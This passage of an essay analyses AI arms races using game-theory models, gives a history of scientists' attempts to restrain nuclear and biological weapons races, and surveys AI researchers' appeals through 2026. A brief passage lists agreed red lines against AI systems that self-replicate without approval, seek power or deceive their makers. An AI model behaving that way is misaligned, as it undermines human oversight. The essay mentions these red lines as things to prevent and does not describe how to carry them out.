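*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that *C* does not matter at all. Because everyone bears the catastrophe, its cost appears equally in every player's payoff and cancels out, so even an existential risk does not deter anyone from racing. This follows if a state is choosing between first and second place in a race that somebody will finish regardless, but not if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely, as it does when both states stop. A government that is sure its rival will carry on has much less reason to hold back because of the danger.

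All these models also treat a state as a single person, but a country can race against its own interest if racing benefits the people who decide. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years. A company's chief executive may gain enormously from winning while bearing only one person's share of a disaster. A reader of the LessWrong essay added that for an ageing decision-maker, getting superintelligence quickly might mean living more or less forever.

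### Races that take time

Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two competitors can change speed at any moment. The competitors are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety, meaning both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays within what is safe. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can strike at any time.

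Each company's progress increases its own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a lower rate β. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace together. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. Between these two thresholds, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

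With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, those limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant risk of 0.3 beyond the safe level would make racing unavoidable when *g* is 0.5 and unstable when *g* is 0.9. When safety is improving quickly, a company gives up little by keeping pace with it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. Companies keep their newest systems private for a while, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer they do, the bigger the lead a cheater can build before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, companies can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high and companies cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

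This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, where information increased the danger, because the two models concern different kinds of information. A state that learns its rival is level with it has a reason to hurry, while a state that learns its rival is keeping its promise has a reason to keep its own. Unfortunately, a report on a rival's latest model often reveals both how advanced the rival is and whether it is keeping its promise.

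### What researchers can change

AI researchers can influence several of these quantities by changing what governments believe.

Researchers can argue that losing control would be catastrophic, which raises a leader's estimate of *C*. Roussel and colleagues think this has begun, because researchers' public warnings in 2023 came shortly before 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. But the White House's 2025 plan was mainly about speed. Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. So an official who accepts the model's 15 per cent risk might still race.

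Persuading only one government that *C* is higher may not stop either from racing. Suppose the United States comes to believe *C* is 5 while China still believes it is 1, and the other figures are those of the winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. China then races whatever the United States does. The United States would pause if China did, but because China races, it races too. It would pause alone only if its estimate of *C* rose above 8.9.

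Researchers may find it easier to provide evidence about *W* than about *C*, because they know a good deal about how quickly competitors copy each other's methods. They know much less about whether a short lead would be enough to disarm a nuclear power, so they would need military experts to make that part of the argument. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the *C* at which trust becomes possible. Evidence that effort doesn't reliably decide who wins raises σ, which has a similar effect.

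The effect of safety research depends on what it improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety reduces what a state gives up by holding back. Roussel and colleagues' model supports the worry that safety research can tempt a state to race, since cutting the risk to 5 per cent raised the lower threshold. Methods that take years to apply might therefore do more to encourage restraint than methods a government can add at the last minute.

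None of this shows a government what its rival intends. An American scientist can convince the White House that it is in a trust dilemma, but with a *C* of 2 the White House would still need to be 79 per cent sure that China was holding back before doing the same. A Chinese colleague's assurance is unlikely to give it that much confidence, which is why so many writers turn to verification.

### Telling the two games apart

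A government in a prisoner's dilemma would keep building even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, whereas one in a trust dilemma would stop too. Nobody has been able to observe directly which of these a government would do, and public statements help very little. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. People in either dilemma would say such things, because even in a prisoner's dilemma each would like the others to slow down.

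Actions that involve some sacrifice are better evidence. If one country visibly delayed a large training run and the other then did the same, that would suggest a trust dilemma, especially if it happened more than once. If the other sped up, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, or that the second country was behind and saw a chance to catch up. The country that goes first might not lose much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down for a time while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 per cent of what it would have gained by racing from the start. The parameters are invented, so the true loss could be much higher.

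A government's attitude to inspections of its own laboratories would also help show whether it faces a trust dilemma. If it does, it wants its rival to believe it is holding back, so it has a reason to invite inspectors. A government that planned to cheat would want to inspect its rival without being inspected itself. However, an honest government might also keep inspectors out to protect military secrets, so a refusal would be weaker evidence than an invitation.

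Researchers could track how long it takes a rival to match each major advance, and test whether methods for controlling AI still work as models become more capable. They would find it harder to learn whether leaders prefer a world without superintelligence to one in which only their own country has it. Records of private deliberations would be the best evidence, but governments usually keep those secret for decades.

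## What scientists' cooperation did in earlier arms races

Governments have opened many of their records on nuclear weapons, so historians can compare what scientists tried to do with what leaders were telling each other in private. Between 1939 and the end of the Cold War, scientists tried all five routes (withholding their work, common rules, advice, private channels and tools for checking agreements) and failed more often than they succeeded.

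### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared an atomic bomb years before anyone knew how to build one. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that in 1935 Szilard wanted nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the ideas he had at the time for a nuclear chain reaction would not work, and they disliked secrecy on principle.

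In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, the reaction would spread and give off enormous energy. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep quiet about this work. Fermi answered "Nuts!" By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had estimated that each split released about two neutrons, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi on whether to publish, and Fermi then asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

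Under the plan Szilard and his friends designed, physicists would still send papers to journals, so that they could later prove who had been first, but the editors would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate. So did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

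The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments. He first replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because his team had read a news report that wrongly implied Americans had already published the main result. He soon cabled that he would publish. He believed in open science, needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. He also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, because as far as he knew only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

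Joliot-Curie's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. The article led a British physicist to warn his government and three German scientists to write to theirs, and both governments began to support research. As can happen in a trust dilemma, a single laboratory undid a pact that most of the others had accepted, even though Joliot-Curie thought the idea was reasonable.

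American physicists succeeded in restricting publication on fission a year later. In April 1940 the government's uranium committee still would not impose secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the scientists do it themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. In June Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest privately. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the physicists' committee controlled everything that Americans published on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but France was falling and he felt that the United States was practically at war.

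Breit had unusually good conditions. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, authors could expect to eventually get credit, and by then the physicists feared Hitler more than they disliked secrecy. Even so, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium just before his rules took hold, because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission.

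The silence may have hurt the German project. Fermi had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found the figure low enough for a reactor to use graphite. He reluctantly agreed to keep it secret. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has argued that the German army also had economic reasons for preferring heavy water, in which case the figure would have mattered less.

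In the Soviet Union the silence had the opposite effect, because it prompted Georgy Flyorov's appeal to Stalin. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that Sergei Kaftanov, the wartime official in charge of science, remembered Flyorov's letters as essential to the Soviet decision to start a programme. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books is more doubtful, since Stalin also had reports from spies about British and German work. The spies probably mattered more, because they gave Moscow a British study that concluded a bomb was feasible, while Flyorov could offer only an inference. Some Soviet scientists had not needed the silence as a hint. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) asked for a military nuclear programme more than a year before Flyorov's appeal, against the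 advice of leading Moscow scientists.

The secrecy also had a large gap. In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says two Soviet physicists used a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain to work out how much material a bomb would need. Their answer was ten kilograms, when many physicists elsewhere had thought it would take tons.

The physicists who kept the secret did so to help win a race against Germany, not to stop their own government from building a bomb. In 1939 Szilard had drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to begin work on one (Nuclear Museum, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016).

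### Refusals and warnings before Hiroshima

Very few scientists refused to build the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious project, and the work went on without him. In the Soviet Union, Holloway says, scientists could decline to join as long as they didn't say why in public. Andrei Sakharov turned down the atomic bomb project more than once before joining work on the hydrogen bomb, and Pyotr Kapitsa withdrew from the committee that ran the Soviet effort. Both governments easily replaced people who left one at a time.

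Bohr tried to prevent a nuclear arms race through persuasion, in a campaign that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later described in The New York Review of Books. Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943 and learned in Britain how far the Allied bomb project had advanced. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an unprecedented arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready. The United States would offer full cooperation in science and industry in return for an "open world", in which no country could hide anything that threatened the rest. Bohr warned that if the Americans waited, the same offer would look like an attempt at coercion.

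Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Niels Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, who seemed interested. Bohr's meeting with Churchill in 1944 went badly because Churchill and his science adviser bickered, leaving Bohr little chance to speak. That August, Roosevelt talked with Bohr at length and left him greatly encouraged.

A few weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret. In their memorandum, published in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr and believed he wanted to tell the whole world. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, discussed the matter with the general in charge of the bomb project and reported in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*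 (1944) that both men saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. By then Bohr had lost access to the president.

Holloway says he shared Bohr's view when he began his book but no longer did when he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him, and might have taken even a friendly message as a threat. He also thinks an open talk in 1945 could have removed some of the bitterness. But when Truman met Stalin at Potsdam that July, he mentioned only a powerful new weapon. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction.

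Other scientists tried to influence how the United States used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. But the government's own scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

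In July Szilard collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms the United States had made public. Szilard sent it through official channels, but the army held on to it, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. After the war Szilard wanted to write to Stalin about worsening US-Soviet relations. He could not get permission under the Logan Act, a 1799 law against private diplomacy, so he published the letter in a magazine.

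By the summer of 1945 the Chicago scientists had little leverage left. Their part of the work was largely finished, and resigning together would not have stopped the army from using the bombs.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb were in a much better position. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The new bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. The committee thought there was a better than even chance that it would work within five years.

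All eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because it could become "a weapon of genocide". They did not claim that this would stop the Soviet Union, but argued that if the Soviets used the weapon, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting all countries to pledge not to build the weapon, and thought that other countries would probably discover a violation, because building the bomb would require a test they could detect.

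In the same report, the committee asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so it was not recommending disarmament.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Eminent physicists were divided over the weapon, and Teller and Lawrence had lobbied for it. When Truman's advisers met with him to discuss it, he asked whether the Russians could build it, was told that they could, and ended the meeting within minutes. Holloway's account allows a comparison with the Soviet decision.

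| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | | Two groups begin design studies after a spy reports on American ideas |
| Summer 1949 | | Physicists recommend going ahead, but the project's chief, Lavrentiy Beria, does nothing |
| October 1949 | Advisers oppose an all-out effort | |
| January 1950 | Truman announces the programme | |
| February 1950 | | Beria asks for draft orders at once, and Stalin signs them |
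| November 1952 | Test of ten megatons | |
| August 1953 | | Test of a different, smaller design, 0.4 megatons |
| November 1955 | | Test of a full two-stage bomb, 1.6 megatons |

The Soviet leadership clearly reacted to Truman's announcement, but it would probably have gone ahead with the project eventually anyway, since its physicists had recommended it and were already at work. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

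In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), the physicist Herbert York nevertheless judged the committee's advice basically correct. His conclusion is compatible with Sakharov's because the committee's majority had never relied on Soviet restraint. Fermi and Rabi's proposal did depend on it, but nobody put the proposal to the Soviet government, so there is no way to know whether the two countries were in a trust dilemma.

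The advice badly damaged Oppenheimer's career. At a 1954 hearing on whether he could still be trusted with secrets, a government lawyer read his 1949 words back to him, as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported. He lost his security clearance, and other advisers could see the risk of opposing a weapon.

Soviet physicists gave their own leaders a similar warning. In March 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, and several colleagues wrote that a war with 50 to 100 hydrogen bombs could end all life on Earth. Nikita Khrushchev, who had lost sleep over his first briefing on nuclear weapons, told his generals in 1959 that the party leadership had a rule against getting into a war. But he kept building the weapons, and by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had about 40,000. Both governments came to believe that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and both concluded that they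 should avoid fighting one and keep a large arsenal for deterrence.

### Pugwash and the test ban

Soviet scientists had almost no contact with Western colleagues from the late 1930s until 1955, when Moscow relaxed its rules for a Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The reviewer of Holloway's book remembered a young Soviet physicist telling an American how glad he was that his group had been "told to be nice and friendly". In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries held the first Pugwash conference, named after the village in Nova Scotia where they met. Rotblat helped run the conferences for decades.

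Such contacts also contributed to the nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1958, the governments themselves sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether a country could secretly test nuclear weapons. The experts, from four Western and four Communist countries, agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States then offered to negotiate a ban, and the nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn.

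The scientific agreement didn't last. New American underground tests suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about distinguishing small explosions from earthquakes, and Teller and other opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large cavern. Soviet officials saw these findings as an excuse. The main dispute became how many inspections each country would have to allow, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union started testing again.

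Private contacts between scientists produced a useful idea and, within a few months, contributed to a damaging misunderstanding. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, scientists suggested that each side place sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on the other's territory to reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December and also offered two or three inspections a year. He believed that the Americans would accept this, partly because of informal conversations, including one between Kennedy's science adviser and a Soviet scientist. When Washington asked for more inspections, he felt tricked.

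In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the problem by banning tests everywhere except underground. Sakharov had pressed his superiors for such a ban. Fear of radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis also gave the leaders strong reasons of their own, so the scientists probably deserve only modest credit. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race, since both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before.

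### Missile defence and the seismometers at Semipalatinsk

American scientists had more influence on the limits on missile defence the superpowers accepted in 1972. When American leaders argued in June 1967 that defences could be dangerous, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea, as Soviet scientists at Pugwash had at first. A month later Sakharov wrote to the party leadership in favour of an agreement and asked to publish his arguments. The leadership refused, but agreed to talks the following year.

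Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista both give scientists much of the credit for this change. But Washington had also announced in September 1967 that it would build a missile defence, and Moscow had good reason to fear losing a contest in expensive electronics. The American system had so many technical critics that it survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. The scientists were recommending that both governments give up an expensive system that might not work, which is much easier than giving up an effective weapon.

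The clearest case of scientists building a tool for arms control came in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests the year before and wanted the United States to stop too. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers around both countries' main test sites. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, pushed for the plan in Moscow. By July American scientists were recording ground vibrations in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

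The instruments never recorded a Soviet nuclear test, because there were none in 1986 and, when testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet military made the Americans switch the equipment off during explosions. But the team learned how well the local rock carried vibrations, which helped show how small an explosion a network could detect. More importantly, a government that had resisted inspection for decades had let foreigners with measuring equipment work near one of its most secret places. In 1988 the two governments ran their own joint experiment, each measuring a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

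The project did not persuade Reagan to stop testing, and the United States continued until 1992. Its influence on Moscow is harder to judge. Gorbachev was already moving towards accepting inspections, and in September 1986 he agreed to them for large military exercises in Europe. The seismologists may have convinced him that inspections were tolerable, or he may have let them in because he already thought so.

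### Asilomar and the secret Soviet programme

Biologists went further than physicists in making rules for themselves. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. The group feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with principles that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and ruled out a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

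Asilomar worked because the scientists were mainly regulating accidents in their own laboratories. They wanted to resume their research and feared that politicians would impose stricter rules. A few public agencies funded most of the work and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. The industry that later profited from the technique hardly existed. The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda.

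A few Soviet biologists attended. Their country was by then building the largest biological weapons programme in history, and it continued in breach of a treaty banning such weapons that came into force a month after the conference. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had helped to convince the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. He also saw military money as a way to rebuild Soviet genetics, which Trofim Lysenko, a charlatan with Stalin's support, had destroyed. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

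Personal contact between scientists did not expose the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the evidence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons in 1969, found their account plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he was able to take a team to the city to collect its own data. The team compared where the victims had been with the direction of the wind and traced the anthrax to a military laboratory.

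### How much the scientists changed

Scholars who doubt that scientists mattered much usually point to stronger forces. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the Soviet retreat of the late 1980s mainly by economic decline. That explains well why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but it explains less well why he let Americans set up seismometers in Kazakhstan, which saved almost no money. Evangelista's explanation, that Soviet scientists with foreign allies could get specific ideas to a leader who was looking for them, fits that decision better. The two explanations are compatible if economic pressure made Gorbachev want a way out of the arms race and scientists influenced which one he took.

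Scientists may also get too much credit because they wrote so many of the memoirs and letters that historians rely on. Bohr's approach to Roosevelt is famous among physicists, but it did not change what either government did.

Building tools for verification has the best record of the five routes. Seismology gave negotiators something to agree on in 1958 and again in the 1980s, though critics could use the same science to show how a country might cheat. Private channels helped when a leader already wanted an agreement and the scientists could reach him, as Velikhov could reach Gorbachev, but they were useless for finding out what a government was hiding.

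Scientists' advice against a weapon worked when its military value was doubtful. Nixon's generals did not depend on biological weapons, and missile defences might have failed. The government's own scientific advisers were united against the hydrogen bomb, but their advice did not stop it because Truman believed that the Soviet Union could build one too.

Common rules held where scientists controlled the work and had little to lose by complying, but the Asilomar rules had no effect on secret laboratories. Withholding discoveries worked for a while in a single country, during a war, when only one editor's office had to be watched. It also helped that country build the atomic bomb first. In 1985 and 1986, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. Thousands of American academic scientists pledged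 not to take its money, but the programme continued because the government could still turn to weapons laboratories and military contractors. Nobody knows what a boycott on that scale would have done if it had included those laboratories and their Soviet counterparts.

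## What cooperation among AI researchers has achieved so far

The public record shows what AI researchers asked for and what governments and companies did next. Nobody can yet read what leaders told each other in private, as historians of the nuclear arms race can, because researchers have been trying to restrain military uses of AI for only about a decade and most of the government records are still closed.

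### A letter and a boycott

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,000 researchers had signed it by its release, and more than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually did. Governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations in 2014, but those talks have yet to produce a binding treaty. The Pentagon's policy, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but prohibits no type of weapon.

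A smaller group of researchers had more success against a university. In April 2018 more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would stop working with KAIST in South Korea, which had opened a military AI laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Within days KAIST's president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott. The threat was serious because a university depends on foreign visitors and co-authors. But the president also said KAIST had never planned to build such weapons, so the promise may not have changed KAIST's plans, and it didn't bind Hanwha.

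### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. In early 2018 Google employees learned that Google was helping. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

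That June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Within a week it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its AI principles.

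Maven continued with other suppliers. In 2024 Palantir won a contract for Maven software worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google had told its staff that its Maven contract was worth $9 million.

In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance, which employees had won by protesting less than seven years earlier. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

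By then Google's staff also seemed to have less power over the company. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, without success.

### Chinese and Western scientists in the same room

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West for unofficial, or track 2, talks. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Meetings took place in England in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

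In Beijing the participants agreed on several red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to pay for research on verification.

No government has adopted the red lines. But the scientists agreed on them at only their second meeting, whereas American members of Pugwash had to work hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences could be dangerous. The scientists agreed quickly partly because people who attend a dialogue on AI safety are usually worried about AI already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most Chinese or American researchers think.

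Yao has the attention of China's leaders. Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024, a month before the Communist Party passed its resolution calling for oversight of AI security. The timing is weak evidence that Yao influenced the resolution, because Xi's letter praised his teaching and research rather than his views on AI, and Chinese regulators had been issuing rules for AI since at least 2021.

### From a prohibition to a set of brakes

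The largest appeals by researchers have concerned the most capable models, not weapons. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading laboratory paused.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably. More than 800 people had signed by the day of its release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the statement later had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

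No great power adopted the moratorium. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned in response that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection applies to the United States stopping alone, which the signatories had not proposed, though they also hadn't said how anyone would get China to stop.

The next large appeal was much more modest. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026), including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

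The signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of AI development, especially once AI systems do much of it themselves, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. He said they didn't want a pause but were concerned about how AI was advancing, and that the companies wanted the option of pausing later with a third party's support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the list of signatories also hides disagreements. The statement calls for international action, but the companies that SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) names as the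 signatories' employers are American or British, so it looks more like cooperation between commercial rivals than between the two great powers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) explained in more detail what governments might do. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They warn that if AI took over the work of improving AI, years of progress could happen within months. A small lead could then become decisive, and they think even the prospect of this could lead to international conflict.

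InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes the researchers' proposals. Governments would place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report how much of their research AI was doing and how fast it was progressing. Governments could also limit how quickly capabilities grew and stop dangerous experiments. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, so their employers have not promised to accept any of this.

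In 2018, Google employees asked their own company to stop doing something, whereas the appeals of 2026 ask governments to act. One reason for the difference is that a laboratory that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, and an agreement between laboratories to slow down together might break competition law. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he asked Washington for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

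The legislators behind three state AI safety laws wanted the AI companies to act first. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to work together to slow the development of frontier AI.

The signatories may have had more power than they used. Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research, so if even half of the 1,324 were researchers, a joint refusal to train the next generation of models would have been a serious problem for their employers. But signing a request is much easier than risking a job, and nearly a quarter of the first signatories signed even the request anonymously.

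Researchers' bargaining power may not last. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If that share keeps rising, a strike by researchers will disrupt a company or a government less each year.

### The president's answer

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, reporters asked President Trump about it. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, the Associated Press reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

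House speaker Mike Johnson was more receptive. He wanted "some guardrails", though not at the cost of America's lead over China, and suggested that industry leaders all meet in one room. On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of several of the largest AI companies. He promised that day never to "stifle" AI and said there was no "second place" in the race with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

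The previous week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made the agreement sound like a concession, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

In terms of the earlier models, the researchers were trying to persuade President Trump that losing control would be catastrophic. He replied that it would not happen and that winning mattered most. Haas's theory of epistemic communities applies to leaders who know they don't understand a problem, but Trump spoke as if he understood this one.

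The government had nevertheless slowed some AI companies down before the July statement. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The administration therefore seems less opposed to restrictions than the president's remarks suggest. But officials restricted particular products for national security reasons, which they could also do while trying to win a race.

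### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI company, let the American military use its Claude models for most purposes but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use what it bought for any lawful purpose.

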